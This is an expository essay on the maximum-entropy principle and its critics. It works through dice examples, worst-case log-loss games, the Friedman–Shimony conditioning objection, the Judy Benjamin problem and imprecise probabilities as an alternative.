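Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, used the centre of the set of feasible distributions to challenge Jaynes. They imagined a three-sided die from a novelty shop. A friend has thrown it many times and reports only that the average was 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. But the probabilities of a one and a three must be equal and cannot exceed 0.5, whereas the probability of a two can be as high as 1, so Neapolitan and Jiang would be inclined to bet on the two. Treating the feasible distributions as equally probable gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). As a check, they treated every combination of counts averaging 2 as equally probable and updated by Bayes's theorem. The probability of a two on the next throw approached 0.5 as the number of throws grew.

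Miller and Soleimani (2015), in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*, replied with a count like Wallis's. In 1,000 throws, equal frequencies arise in more than 10²⁴ times as many sequences as the frequencies (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) do. They added that the only real assumption is that sequences with the same counts are equally probable.

Their calculation also requires sequences with different counts to be equally probable, which Neapolitan and Jiang deny. In 1,000 throws averaging 2, the number of ones equals the number of threes and can be anything from 0 to 500, so there are 501 possible lists of counts. An even prior over distributions makes these lists equally probable. If one list has 10²⁴ times as many sequences as another, each of its sequences is then 10²⁴ times less probable, which cancels the advantage. The huge ratio makes one list more probable only if we already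 assume that all sequences are equally probable, so it is no evidence for that assumption.

Miller and Soleimani also objected to the Bayesian check. They thought that treating all the lists as equally probable was incompatible with the law of large numbers, by which the frequencies in a long run settle at the true probabilities. But the law applies to a die with given probabilities. Someone who does not know those probabilities can be sure that the frequencies will settle and have no idea where they will settle.

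Finally, they pointed out that maximum entropy would itself give (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) if the analyst added an expected squared score of 4.5 as a constraint. But with three outcomes, the expected score and the expected squared score already determine every probability.

Neapolitan and Jiang concluded that the answer depends on the case. They would accept maximum entropy for a die from a reputable gambling supplier and use the centre for one from a novelty shop. This seems right, though many real dice fall in between. A run of 1,000 throws averaging exactly 2 is about 15 times as probable with a fair die as under an even prior over distributions. After seeing such a run, a buyer who had given a 10 per cent chance that the die was fair, and otherwise held the even prior, would raise that chance to 63 per cent and put the probability of a two at 0.39.

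### The prior behind the maximum-entropy forecast

Porta Mana makes the buyer's prior explicit. He assumes that the throws are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a potentially endless series of throws, this amounts to being uncertain about the long-run frequencies q. The probability of a sequence is then the average of q₁^{n₁} q₂^{n₂} … q₆^{n₆} over a prior density for q, which exchangeability does not determine.

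Porta Mana chooses one that is approximately proportional to exp(−L D(q‖r)) when L is large. Here r is a reference distribution, such as the fair die, and L expresses how strongly the gambler expects the long-run frequencies to be close to it. After N throws with a known average, Bayes's theorem leads to three different results:

- If N is much larger than L, and L is itself large, the data first restrict q to frequencies with the observed average. The prior then picks out the feasible distribution closest to r, which is the maximum-entropy one if r is uniform.
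- If L is much larger than N, the forecast stays at r and practically ignores the average.
- If L is zero in the exponential formula, the prior is flat, and a long run leads to the centre of the feasible set.

Neapolitan and Jiang therefore disagree with their critics about L. To forecast with the maximum-entropy distribution, a gambler must start out confident that the die is nearly fair, then see enough throws to accept the observed average despite that confidence. The gambler changes the expected score to match the average and otherwise keeps the forecast as close to fair as that average permits. Starting with this confidence is reasonable because manufacturers try to make dice fair, but it is a belief about dice that does not follow from knowing nothing.

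A different prior leads to a different entropy. If the gambler thinks that only the frequency of sixes matters for predicting a six, and not how the other results divide among the remaining faces, the prior must belong to the Dirichlet family. When the prior is sharply peaked and the run is very long even relative to that sharpness, the forecast maximises Burg's entropy, Σ ln pᵢ. Landy's approximation to the centre for many outcomes, pᵢ = 1/(a + bfᵢ) with constants a and b, maximises the same quantity.

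Exponential distributions also arise if the analyst assumes from the start that the average score is the only feature of past throws relevant to future ones. Porta Mana considers this assumption too strong. If the friend later reported the average squared score from the same throws, an analyst using the maximum-entropy rule would add it as a constraint, but one who had assumed that only the average score matters would have to ignore it.

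Because the result depends on choosing a suitable prior, Porta Mana denies that he has derived a principle and concludes that maximum entropy "is not a principle at all". He adds that information-theoretic arguments of the same kind, applied one level up to justify the prior for q, leave L and r undetermined and seem to lead to an infinite regress.

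## Least committed as safest in the worst case

A third defence of maximum entropy treats the choice of a distribution as a game. A forecaster announces a probability for each face of the die, and an imaginary opponent, called Nature, picks the die's true distribution from the feasible set. When face x comes up, the forecaster's loss is the log loss, −ln p(x). The forecaster knows that the expected score is 4.5 but not which distribution Nature has picked, and wants to minimise the largest possible expected loss.

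I. J. Good described the log-loss game in 1952, and *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (Topsøe, 1979) based the maximum-entropy rule on an equivalent game. In that version, an observer chooses a code for reporting the throws, and the observer's loss is the average length of a code word. An ideal code assigns a word of −log₂ p bits to an outcome of probability p, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a forecast. According to Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, Pfaffelhuber had the same idea independently, and later writers often overlooked both works.

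### The same expected loss against every feasible die

With the maximum-entropy forecast, a one costs 2.91 nats, and each further point of score reduces the cost by 0.371, down to 1.06 for a six. As the earlier proof showed, the expected loss therefore depends only on the expected score:

3.283 − 0.371 × 4.5 = 1.614 nats, or 2.33 bits.

If Nature picks "four or five", the forecaster's loss is 1.80 half the time and 1.43 the other half. If Nature picks "one or six", the loss is 2.91 with probability 0.3 and 1.06 with probability 0.7. The average loss is 1.614 in both cases, as it is for every other feasible distribution.

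Any other forecast r does worse against at least one of Nature's choices. Nature can pick the maximum-entropy distribution p* itself, and the expected loss of r is then

−Σ pᵢ* ln rᵢ = H(p*) + D(p*‖r).

The worst case for r therefore exceeds 1.614 by at least D(p*‖r). For "heavy six" this gives a lower bound of 1.74, and the actual worst case is 2.30, which occurs when the die never lands on a six. The fair-die forecast has a loss of 1.79 under every distribution, which shows that a forecast with constant loss is safest only if that loss is as low as possible.

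Now suppose Nature must reveal its distribution first. The forecaster's best reply is to announce the same distribution, which makes the expected loss equal to that distribution's entropy, so Nature maximizes it by choosing p*. The expected loss is again 1.614, so neither player gains by moving second. This makes p* the least favourable distribution for log-loss forecasting, meaning the feasible distribution under which the best possible forecast has the highest expected loss.

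The guarantee applies only to expected losses, and only if the constraint is true. If the true expected score is 4, the maximum-entropy forecast has an expected loss of 1.80, slightly more than that of the fair-die forecast.

### How far the theorem extends

Topsøe proved the result for any countable list of outcomes, provided the feasible set is convex (it contains every blend of its members) and its members' entropies have an upper limit. The safest forecast is then unique, and its worst-case loss equals that limit.

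Sets defined by known expectations are always convex, but sets defined by other kinds of knowledge may not be. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Both feasible distributions have zero entropy, so maximizing entropy doesn't favor either, and announcing either one risks an infinite loss. The safest forecast is ½ for each side, which is not one of the feasible distributions.

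A safest forecast can exist even when a maximum-entropy distribution does not. In the earlier example, where x, x² and x³ have expectations 0, 1 and 1, the standard normal density is not feasible. But its log loss depends only on x², so its expected loss is 1.42 under every feasible density. Every other forecast has a higher expected loss under feasible densities close enough to the normal.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended the theorem to other decisions. They consider any set of actions and any loss L(x, a) for taking action a when the outcome is x. The generalised entropy of a distribution P is the smallest expected loss available to someone who knows P:

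H(P) = the smallest value of the expectation of L(x, a) under P, over all actions a.

For log loss, the generalised entropy is Shannon's entropy. Some feasible distribution has the largest generalised entropy if there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, and the feasible set is closed and convex. Under a further technical condition, which always holds when there are finitely many actions, a safest action also exists and is optimal against that distribution. The safest action may have to be a random choice between actions.

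Log loss is unbounded, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs incurs an infinite loss. For unbounded losses and infinitely many outcomes, Grünwald and Dawid require more conditions. In one version, every feasible distribution must have an optimal action and a finite entropy, the entropies must be bounded above, probability must not be able to escape to infinity, and the losses must satisfy a continuity condition. When the constraints are known expectations, it is enough that an action is optimal against some feasible distribution and that its loss is a constant plus multiples of the constrained quantities. Such an action is safest. This argument applies to the die and to the normal density with a known mean and variance, although none of their general theorems covers the normal case.

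The game does not determine the reference measure. For a continuous quantity, log loss is −ln(p(x)/m(x)), and Grünwald and Dawid point out that changing the reference measure m changes the whole decision problem. Changing the list of outcomes does too. If the forecaster forecasts only "six" or "not six", Nature can make the chances even, and the safest probability for a six rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

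### Other penalties select other distributions

Squared-error scoring, also called the Brier score, charges the forecaster the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting the face that came up as 1 and the others as 0. For a forecast q, this is

1 − 2q(x) + Σ qᵢ².

The corresponding generalised entropy is 1 − Σ pᵢ², so the safest forecast minimises Σ pᵢ². This is the order-2 solution, and its expected loss is 0.776 against every feasible distribution. The worst expected losses of five forecasts are:

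| Forecast | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| Order 2 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Fair die | 1.79 | 0.83 |
| Heavy six | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| Top four | infinite | 0.94 |

The order-2 forecast does badly under log loss because it gives a one a probability of only 0.024, and Nature can pick "one or six". Squared error penalizes such mistakes less, since the loss on a single throw is at most 2. Under squared error, it can even be safe to give a face zero probability. The order-2 solution for an expected score of 5 does this for the one and the two, yet Nature cannot raise the expected loss by using those faces.

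Two simpler tasks lead to feasible distributions that are very different from p*. In the first, the gambler names a face and loses 1 if it does not come up. The least favourable distribution is the one whose largest probability is smallest, which for this die is "top four". A safe strategy is to guess three, four, five and six at random with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is right at least a quarter of the time. Always guessing six is also optimal against "top four", but it is never right if Nature picks "four or five". Grünwald and Dawid warn that finding the distribution with the largest generalised entropy is not enough for problems of this kind, because some actions that are optimal against it are unsafe.

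In the second task, the gambler predicts the score as a number and pays the squared error of the prediction. Generalised entropy is now the variance, and the least favourable distribution is "one or six", with a variance of 5.25. The safest prediction is 4.5. The least favourable distribution is different again when the task is to estimate the position of a density from observations.

So "the safest distribution" has meaning only for a given task and penalty. Log loss suits data compression, where it measures code length, and gamblers who reinvest all their capital. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair-die odds, paying six times the stake on the winning face. A gambler who divides the capital in the maximum-entropy proportions before every throw has an average logarithmic growth of ln 6 − 1.614 = 0.178 per throw, whichever feasible distribution the die has. Over a long series, this multiplies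 the capital by about 1.2 per throw. If the die shows only fours and fives, a gambler who divides the capital according to "heavy six" loses 40 per cent of it on every throw.

The result doesn't help to price a single £100 ticket on a six. If the loss is measured in pounds, a buyer guarding against the worst case would pay nothing and a seller doing the same would ask for £70, so the maximum-entropy price of £34.75 protects neither of them.

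### Can log loss be the default?

Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, argue for using log loss when a person does not know what losses a belief will lead to. They defend objective Bayesianism, which holds that strengths of belief should be probabilities, should fit the evidence about physical probabilities, and should otherwise be no more extreme than the evidence demands. Philosophers usually defend the first of these norms by showing that anyone who violates it can be made to lose for certain, the second by appealing to losses in repeated bets, and the third by appealing to worst-case log loss. Landes and Williamson derive all three from worst-case loss.

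They lay down four conditions for a default loss:

- Fully believing a true proposition costs nothing.
- The loss increases as belief in the true proposition falls.
- The loss due to a proposition depends only on the strength of belief in that proposition.
- Losses on independent matters add up.

If someone believes two independent propositions to degrees x and y, they believe the conjunction to degree xy. The last condition therefore requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and only f(x) = −k ln x, with k positive, satisfies this together with the other conditions. The squared penalty (1 − x)² violates the last condition. For two independent propositions each believed to degree ½, the separate penalties are 0.25 each and sum to 0.5, but the penalty for their conjunction is 0.56. The Brier score fails the third condition because it depends on how the forecaster distributes the remaining probability.

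These conditions are reasonable for a code, but it is less clear why someone who doesn't know the losses should assume they are additive. A person who will be judged by squared error gains nothing by preparing for log loss. Assuming a particular loss function out of ignorance also resembles adopting a particular distribution out of ignorance, which is the step the argument was meant to justify.

Landes and Williamson need a further choice to reach Shannon's entropy. To show that beliefs should be probabilities, they must score a person's belief in every proposition, not only in the most detailed possibilities. They do this by weighting the different ways of partitioning the possibilities, and each system of weights has its own entropy. For each system that covers every proposition, the safest belief is the feasible distribution that maximizes that system's entropy. One of their examples is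 equivalent to a four-sided die with an expected value of 1.7. Maximizing Shannon's entropy gives a probability of 0.549 to rolling a one, compared with 0.533 when every partition has equal weight and 0.519 when only the two-part partitions are used.

Shannon's entropy gives weight only to the finest partition, so it does not cover every proposition. Landes and Williamson reach it as a limit by shrinking the weights of the other partitions towards zero, and they count a limit of acceptable beliefs as acceptable. They prefer it to the alternatives because they require that adding an unrelated proposition to the language should change nothing. In the example, such an addition lowers the 0.533 to 0.530 and the 0.519 to 0.502 but leaves Shannon's figure unchanged. They conjecture that, among the suitable entropies, only Shannon's meets this requirement. The worst-case argument therefore narrows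 the options, but the preference for Shannon's entropy comes from the requirement about language. They conclude that a person may hold any sufficiently cautious distribution that fits the evidence, and that the maximum-entropy one is a natural choice.

Sakthivadivel makes the stronger claim that maximum entropy is "a universally Bayes optimal decision rule". A decision is Bayes optimal if it has the smallest expected loss under a given distribution. In his setting, an analyst knows the average error V of a labeling rule and infers the distribution of the true labels. With many samples, the conditional limit theorem leads to a density proportional to q exp(−λV), where q is the reference distribution. According to his theorem, this inference is Bayes optimal if and only if relative entropy measures the error between distributions.

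The "if" half of the proof assumes what is at issue. By that stage the limit theorem has already fixed the inferred density, and the proof simply takes relative entropy as the loss. The "only if" half writes the loss as ∫ p f(p) dx and requires its derivative to vanish at the inferred density p₀:

f(p) + p f′(p) = 0 at p = p₀.

Sakthivadivel finds that f(p) = ln(p/q) + λV − 1 satisfies this condition and says that the solution is unique by continuity. But the condition applies only at p₀, and many other losses satisfy it. For example, the squared distance ∫ (p − p₀)² dx has the derivative 2(p − p₀), which is also zero at p₀. The proof therefore does not show that the loss must be relative entropy. The theorem also does not involve an opponent or a worst case, so it does not support the claim that maximum entropy gives the safest forecast.

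### Caution as an attitude to risk

Someone who accepts log loss may still not want to prepare for the worst case, since no opponent chooses a die's distribution to increase the forecaster's loss. Topsøe acknowledges that the game rests on the cautious principle that "what can go wrong does go wrong". Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should adopt this principle, and they note that worst-case methods have their own problems.

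How much maximum entropy adds to a gambler's expected loss depends on the die's expected score. For a gambler who considers all feasible distributions equally probable, the best forecast is the centre of the feasible set. When the expected score is 4.5, switching to maximum entropy adds less than 0.01 nats per throw to this gambler's expected loss, a small increase for protection against the worst case. When the expected score is 5.5, the expected loss is 0.86 nats per throw with the centre and 0.95 with maximum entropy. But the centre is riskier, because its loss is 1.28 if the die shows only fives and sixes. Which forecast is better depends on how much the gambler trusts the even prior and how much a bad outcome would hurt.

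Two forecasters who both use log loss and prepare for the worst case can still announce different probabilities, because one may want to limit the loss itself and the other the regret. Regret is the amount by which a forecaster's loss exceeds that of someone who knew the true distribution. For the maximum-entropy forecast, it equals 1.614 minus the entropy of the true distribution, and it reaches 1.24 if the die shows a five with probability 0.875 and otherwise a one. The forecast that minimises the largest regret gives a six a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.35. Its regret never exceeds 1.06, but its worst-case log loss is higher than that of the maximum-entropy forecast. Grünwald and Dawid show that their theorems carry over to regret, which they consider a natural loss in many statistical problems.

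Announcing a forecast also does not require believing it. A gambler who believes no single feasible distribution can still announce p* because it is safe, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Landes and Williamson connect announcing with believing by following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that people are in a sense betting all their lives. Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. If strengths of belief guide every action in this way, a safe policy for bets is also a policy for belief. A gambler who rejects that connection can keep the whole feasible set as an opinion and use the maximum-entropy distribution only when asked for a forecast that will be scored by log loss.

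## What the maximum-entropy distribution is committed to

A gambler who adopts the maximum-entropy distribution as an opinion, and not only as a forecast for scoring, takes on six probabilities for a single throw, odds on long series of throws, and a policy for responding to new information. The commitments about long series and new information can be strong even when the distribution is as spread out as possible over a single throw.

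### A face that can only lose probability

The philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published the best-known objection of this kind in 1971. They wrote about the energy levels of a physical system, but a three-sided die is simpler. With no information about the die, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. Once the gambler learns the expected score, the probabilities change by a constant factor r from one face to the next, so the two has a probability of

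p₂ = 1/(1/r + 1 + r).

The sum of r and 1/r is at least 2, and equals 2 only when r is 1. The probability of a two is therefore at most 1/3, and equals 1/3 only when the expected score is 2. It is 0.268 for an expected score of 2.5 and 0.084 for 2.9.

Suppose the gambler has not yet heard the expected score but has a probability for each figure he might hear. By the law of total probability, his present probability for a two is the average of the probabilities he would have after hearing each figure, weighted by how probable that figure is. This average has to be 1/3. Since no figure can raise the probability above 1/3, he must give zero probability to the figures that would lower it, which means he must already be certain that the expected score is 2.

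Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, restates the problem in Bayesian terms. If a certain kind of news can lower a probability but never raise it, the probability was too high to begin with. A bookmaker could exploit this by selling the gambler a £100 ticket on the two for £33.33 today. Tomorrow, after hearing the expected score, the gambler would sell the ticket back for £33.33 at best, and for about £27 if the expected score is 2.5. In the physical version, someone who knew only a system's energy levels would have to be certain that its surroundings were infinitely hot, because only then are all the levels equally probable.

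The original proof needed an outcome exactly in the middle, which an ordinary die does not have. Shimony (1973) removed this condition in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* for any quantity with three or more distinct values. On a six-sided die, the maximum-entropy probability of rolling a three or a four is never above 1/3, and it is 0.28 when the expected score is 4.5. The problem does not arise for a coin, because the expectation alone determines both probabilities.

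The argument assumes that the gambler starts with equal probabilities, has prior probabilities for the news, and responds to the news by maximising entropy. It also assumes that this response is ordinary conditioning, so the new probabilities are the old ones conditional on the news. Jaynes's defenders have either rejected one of these assumptions or accepted the conclusion.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, accepted it. They argued that "the expected value is the midpoint" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" lead to the same distribution because the two statements mean the same thing. Friedman replied that only someone who already accepts Jaynes's rule would treat them as equivalent. He is right, since a gambler who has seen a million throws average 2 knows something about the die that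 one who has never seen it thrown does not.

Gage and Hestenes defended the certainty differently, pointing out that equal probabilities already imply an expected score of 2. But expecting a score of 2 doesn't mean being certain that later evidence will leave the expectation at 2. Friedman added that if it did, a Bayesian could never learn that an expectation differed from its prior value.

Caticha instead rejects the equal starting probabilities for some gamblers. A gambler who doesn't know which quantities matter should start with 1/3 on each face. But one who knows that the expected score is the relevant quantity, but not its value, should start with a prior density for λ, as in the earlier correction for small samples. With the same normal density as before, a two has a starting probability of 0.26, and learning the expected score can raise or lower it. This removes the contradiction,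 but the gambler has to supply a prior for λ, and equal probabilities no longer describe his ignorance of the expected score.

### Can anyone condition on an expected score?

The most common reply is that an expectation is not an event. The outcomes of a throw are one, two and three, and no set of them corresponds to "the expected score is 2.5". According to *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, such information has the wrong type for Bayes's rule because it describes the distribution, not the outcome. If so, there is no conditional probability of a two given an expected score of 2.5, and the law of total probability cannot be applied because it averages conditional probabilities of this kind.

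This is true of the three outcomes, but the gambler learns the expected score somehow, perhaps from a friend or a report, and he can assign probabilities to such events. If he plans to respond to every possible report by maximising entropy, the bookmaker's scheme still works. The reply works better for someone who has the constraint from the start and is assigning probabilities for the first time, because that person never held the probability of 1/3 that the bookmaker exploits.

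Friedman also considered a gambler who learns only a range for the expected score, since no finite amount of evidence fixes an expectation exactly. If the range is 2.4 to 2.6, the entropy is largest at 2.4, and the probability of a two falls to 0.29. If the range includes 2, the probability stays at 1/3. Bounds therefore don't solve the problem, because, like exact values, they can lower the probability of a two but never raise it.

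Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, holds that the disagreement counts against conditioning rather than against maximum entropy. This is a natural position for an objective Bayesian, who wants probabilities to fit the current evidence whatever they were before. But the gambler can still foresee a loss on the two trades, and he would need a reason to keep trading at prices he expects to regret.

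### Williams, Skyrms and Seidenfeld

In simpler cases the two methods agree. P. M. Williams argued in 1980 that conditioning is a special case of minimising relative entropy. Suppose the news makes some event E certain. For every distribution q that gives E a probability of 1,

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p(·|E)) − ln p(E).

The last term is the same for every such q, so the minimum is the old distribution conditional on E. If a gambler starts with the maximum-entropy distribution for a die with an expected score of 4.5 and then learns that the throw was even, minimizing and conditioning both give probabilities of 0.13, 0.28 and 0.59 for two, four and six.

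The agreement also covers Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain observations, such as seeing a cloth by candlelight. If the observation raises the probability of an event E to 0.8, the rule leaves the relative probabilities of the possibilities inside E unchanged, and does the same for those outside it. Minimising relative entropy gives the same result. Caticha and Giffin conclude that Bayesian and entropic updating are completely compatible. But these cases all concern the probabilities of events, and Friedman and Shimony's objection concerns expectations.

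Brian Skyrms tried to close this gap from the other direction, as the title of *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985) indicates. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) explains the method with a six-sided die. The gambler replaces the six outcomes with all the sequences of N throws and gives these sequences equal probabilities. In this larger space, the sequences whose average is close to 5 form an event. When N is large, conditioning on that event gives a probability of 0.021 for a one and 0.478 for a six, which are the maximum-entropy values for an expected score of 5. This is the conditional limit theorem again, with the average as the constraint.

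Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, objected in 1986 that Friedman and Shimony's conclusion applies to this larger space too. When all sequences are equally probable, almost all long ones average close to 3.5, so the gambler is practically certain of such an average before hearing anything. As Seidenfeld read the theorem, any extension that makes conditioning agree with maximum entropy requires this certainty. He therefore denied that maximum entropy is an extension of conditioning.

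Yu replies that a probability of 1 in an infinite space does not rule out the alternatives, so the gambler can still learn that the average is 5 and change his mind. That answers a charge of logical inconsistency, but the gambler would still have given enormous odds against an average of 5 while knowing nothing about the die.

Yu also argues that if the theorem is a problem, it is a problem for every way of extending the space, so conditioning could never handle information about expectations. This seems too strong. Suppose the gambler with the three-sided die spreads his belief evenly over all its possible distributions. Conditioning on an expected score then gives him the distribution at the centre of the feasible set. His probability of rolling a two becomes 1/2 if the expected score is 2, and 1/4 if it is 2.5. Expected scores near 2 are more probable beforehand than those near 1 or 3,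 and the average probability of a two, weighted accordingly, is exactly 1/3. The gambler conditions on an expectation without having been certain of it. His answers differ from those of maximum entropy, so the certainty comes from requiring conditioning to give the maximum-entropy answers.

It also matters which news the gambler conditions on. Uffink found in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that the dispute over conditioning depends crucially on how one turns data into constraints.

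### Ten thousand throws

The same certainty appears if we apply the rule directly to a long run. Suppose a gambler knows only that the average of 10,000 throws has an expectation of 4.5. Maximising the entropy over all 6¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences gives each sequence a probability proportional to exp(0.371 × total score). This factor is a product of one term per throw, so the throws are independent and each has the same probabilities as before, with 0.348 for a six.

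The score on each throw has a variance of 2.30, so the average of 10,000 independent throws has a standard deviation of about 0.015. The gambler is 95 per cent confident that the average will lie between 4.47 and 4.53. But he was told only that its expectation is 4.5. He could instead believe that the die is equally likely to have an expected score of 4 or 5. The average would still have an expectation of 4.5, but it would almost certainly be close to 4 or 5. Both opinions are consistent with what he was told, and maximizing entropy gives the one that leaves almost no doubt about the average.

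In 1972 the physicist Arthur Hobson proved that such near-certainty follows for a wide class of problems when the background data do not link the trials, and he thought it reasonable. If a die turned out to be loaded, a prediction that was "certain" given the data would fail because the data had left out something important.

Shimony replied that the centre of mass of a die described only as a numbered cube could be anywhere inside it. If it lies closer to one face, the opposite face is more likely to come up. To be certain that the long-run average is 3.5, the gambler must give zero probability to every position that would produce another average, and these positions fill a large part of the die. Someone who takes ignorance seriously would not rule those positions out. Hobson is right that a failed prediction need not discredit the method behind it, but Shimony objects to the gambler's confidence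 in the prediction.

A defender of maximum entropy can add the correlation between throws as another constraint, as Pressé and his colleagues do. If the expected score is equally likely to be 4 or 5, the product of two different throws has an expected value of 20.5, compared with 20.25 if the throws were independent. Adding 20.5 as a constraint makes the throws correlated in the maximum-entropy distribution. But a gambler who knows that all the throws come from one die knows only that they may be correlated, not how strongly, so he does not have the figure of 20.5 to use as a constraint.

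### A hundred heads in a row

Independence also prevents the gambler from learning. Suppose someone with no information about a coin gives every sequence of N tosses the same probability. Half of the sequences that begin with 100 heads continue with another head, so the probability of a head on the next toss is still 1/2, as it would be after any other run. Likewise, the gambler who applied the rule to 10,000 throws still gives a six a probability of 0.348 after 1,000 sixes in a row.

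This happens because learning requires dependence between tosses, and dependence lowers entropy. Three tosses have eight possible sequences, and giving each a probability of 1/8 yields an entropy of 2.08 nats. If we instead give each of the four possible numbers of heads a probability of 1/4, divided equally among its sequences, the entropy is 1.94 nats. Each toss still has an even chance of heads, so the first distribution's higher entropy comes entirely from treating the tosses as independent. After two heads, the probability of a third is 1/2 under the first distribution and 3/4 under the second.

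Jaynes knew about this behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points to a passage in Jaynes's textbook about a "poorly informed robot" that gives every sequence the same probability and so never changes its prediction. The description suggests the reply that equal probabilities for sequences suit a reasoner with no grounds for connecting one toss with another, and that anyone who has such grounds should use them. This is a fair account of what the distribution means, but it also shows that the distribution is an unsuitable starting point for anyone who hopes to learn from the tosses, however little they know.

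Shimony noted that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied a range of rules for inductive reasoning and had reasons for rejecting the one that makes trials independent in this way. The alternative is a prior over long-run frequencies. Porta Mana derives maximum-entropy forecasts as approximations to forecasts from such a prior, and his gambler learns from a long enough run. But the gambler learns because of the prior, and maximising entropy over sequences would have excluded that prior.

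### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, tested the rule on an example based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games. Half the area belongs to her Blue Army and half to the Red Army, and each half is divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. An officer then tells her by radio that he does not know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters area.

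It seems that this should change only how Judy divides the probability of Red between its two areas, leaving Blue at 1/2. Minimising relative entropy gives other figures:

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| Red Headquarters | 0.25 | 0.350 |
| Red Second Company | 0.25 | 0.117 |

The reason becomes clear if we let R be the new probability of Red. The relative entropy from the old distribution is

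R ln(R/½) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/½) + Rd,

where d is the relative entropy of (3/4, 1/4) from (1/2, 1/2), which is 0.131. The last term is the cost of changing the odds inside Red, and it is smaller when Red is less probable. The minimum is at R/(1 − R) = exp(−d), so R is 0.467.

More extreme odds raise the probability of Blue further. If the officer had said 7/8, it would have risen to 0.58, and as his figure approaches 1, it approaches 2/3. Any figure other than 1/2 raises it, even one that favours the Second Company area. If Judy expects to receive a figure and plans to use this rule, she is in the same position as Friedman and Shimony's gambler. Her confidence in Blue can never fall, so her present probability of 1/2 is coherent only if she is certain the officer will say 1/2.

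Van Fraassen joked that Judy was indulging in wishful thinking, but he added a reply from Williams in a footnote. In the limiting case, Judy becomes sure she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on this leaves three equally probable quarters, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. If her probabilities should change continuously with the officer's figure, the probability of Blue must also change before the limit. Van Fraassen thought this might be the start of a justification for the rule.

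Even in the limiting case, the argument depends on how the officer chose his message, so Judy has to consider what else he might have said. Suppose he always tells her which of the two Red areas she must be in if she is in Red. He names the correct area if she is in Red, and picks either area with equal probability if she is in Blue. Blue and Red Headquarters then each contribute 1/4 to the probability that he names Headquarters, so when he does, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. It rises to 2/3 only if his message does nothing more than rule out the Second Company area.

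*Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern 2013), first presented in 1997, takes this approach. Judy enlarges the space to include the officer's possible messages and then conditions in the ordinary way. Each Blue quarter keeps its probability of 1/4, which agrees with intuition. But she has to model the officer, which minimising relative entropy seemed to make unnecessary.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends Judy's use of maximum entropy but changes its meaning. In his analysis, she is being charitable to her informant by assuming that his report leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. On this reading, 0.533 depends on both the map and the assumption that the officer's report is complete. That assumption is reasonable for some informants, but it is an additional belief, so someone who adopts it is no longer just staying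 within the evidence.

Yu reports that Vasudevan also supports the figure by extending the space. If 10,000 soldiers are dropped at random and three-quarters of those who land in Red are in the Headquarters area, the most likely number in Blue is about 5,330, because an uneven split is less improbable when fewer soldiers are involved. This argument makes sense if the split arose by chance. It doesn't apply if the officer's 3/4 reflects something about the Red territory itself, such as a swamp in the Second Company area, because the uneven split would then not be a coincidence.

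Other divergences lead to other answers. Douven and Romeijn (2009) observe that the distance rules usually discussed for this problem all change the probability of Red, each to a different value, and that no principle decides between them. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, they argue that Judy can use Jeffrey's rule with Red held at its old probability, and that this is supported by a distance function, relative entropy with the two distributions swapped. The distance added by changing the odds inside Red then depends on Red's old probability, which is fixed, so Judy can't reduce it by lowering Red's new probability. In *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon (2019) gives another example in favour of the swapped measure.

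The swapped measure solves Judy's problem but not the gambler's. For a three-sided die with an expected score of 2.5, it gives a roll of two a probability of 0.226, even further below 1/3 than the 0.268 that maximum entropy gives. A simpler remedy for Judy is to include the officer's remark that he does not know where she is in the information she uses. If she adds the constraint that Blue stays at 1/2, minimising relative entropy gives 0.375 for Red Headquarters and 0.125 for Red Second Company, but she has then decided for herself what the message implies about Blue.

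### Keeping the whole feasible set

Some critics conclude that no single distribution can be uncommitted. The statistician Peter Walley developed the main alternative in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. He represents a person's opinion as a set of distributions. Each event then has a lower and an upper probability, which are the smallest and largest probabilities that distributions in the set give it. For the six-sided die with an expected score of 4.5, a six has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7. The lower probability determines the highest price at which the gambler will buy a ticket, and the upper probability determines the lowest price at which he will sell one.

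This avoids the commitments the critics object to. The probability that 10,000 throws will average between 4.47 and 4.53 can be anything from 0 to 1 when only the expectation of the average is known. The opinion still depends on the constraint being true and on the list of outcomes, but it adds no further assumptions.

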